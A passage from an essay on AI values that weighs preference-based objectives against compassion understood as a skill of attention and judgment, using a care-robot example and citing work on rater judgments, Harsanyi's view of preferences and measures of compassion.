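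The proposal partly reflects current practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate a language model during training usually judge whether its replies are helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they would want for themselves. The researchers also accept that a score based on preferences is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries.

Harsanyi offers the strongest reason to keep preferences. He holds that a person's own wants must be the final test of what is good for them. He thinks something they want can be bad for them only if it conflicts with their own deeper preferences. Under any other test, someone else gets to decide how they should live. Negotiated standards carry some of that risk, particularly for people who have little say in the negotiation. The baby and the dog have no say, so they depend on someone else to raise their interests.

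### A skill instead of an objective

Another view is that compassion is a skill of attention and judgment, which no fixed objective can capture. Strauss and colleagues review several definitions that support this view, though they don't make the argument about machines. In those definitions, compassion starts with noticing suffering and includes staying open to people whose condition or behaviour provokes disgust or anger. An objective can only rank outcomes that the agent has already recognized. If the robot accepts the patient's statement that she is fine, it will record her pain as low, and giving her pain more weight in the objective won't correct that error.

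Defenders of objectives can correctly reply that some formula would fit whatever a compassionate nurse does, but this doesn't help the designer much. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits any reward function if one assumes the right planner. The designer also has to write the objective before the next patient arrives, and a formula worked out after watching the nurse with a hundred patients might still be wrong about that one.

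Calling compassion a skill also doesn't explain how to build it. A machine could perhaps learn it from examples, as people do, but its trainers would need a way to recognize good performance. Strauss and colleagues reviewed nine measures of compassion in people and rated their quality out of 14, with the best scoring 7.
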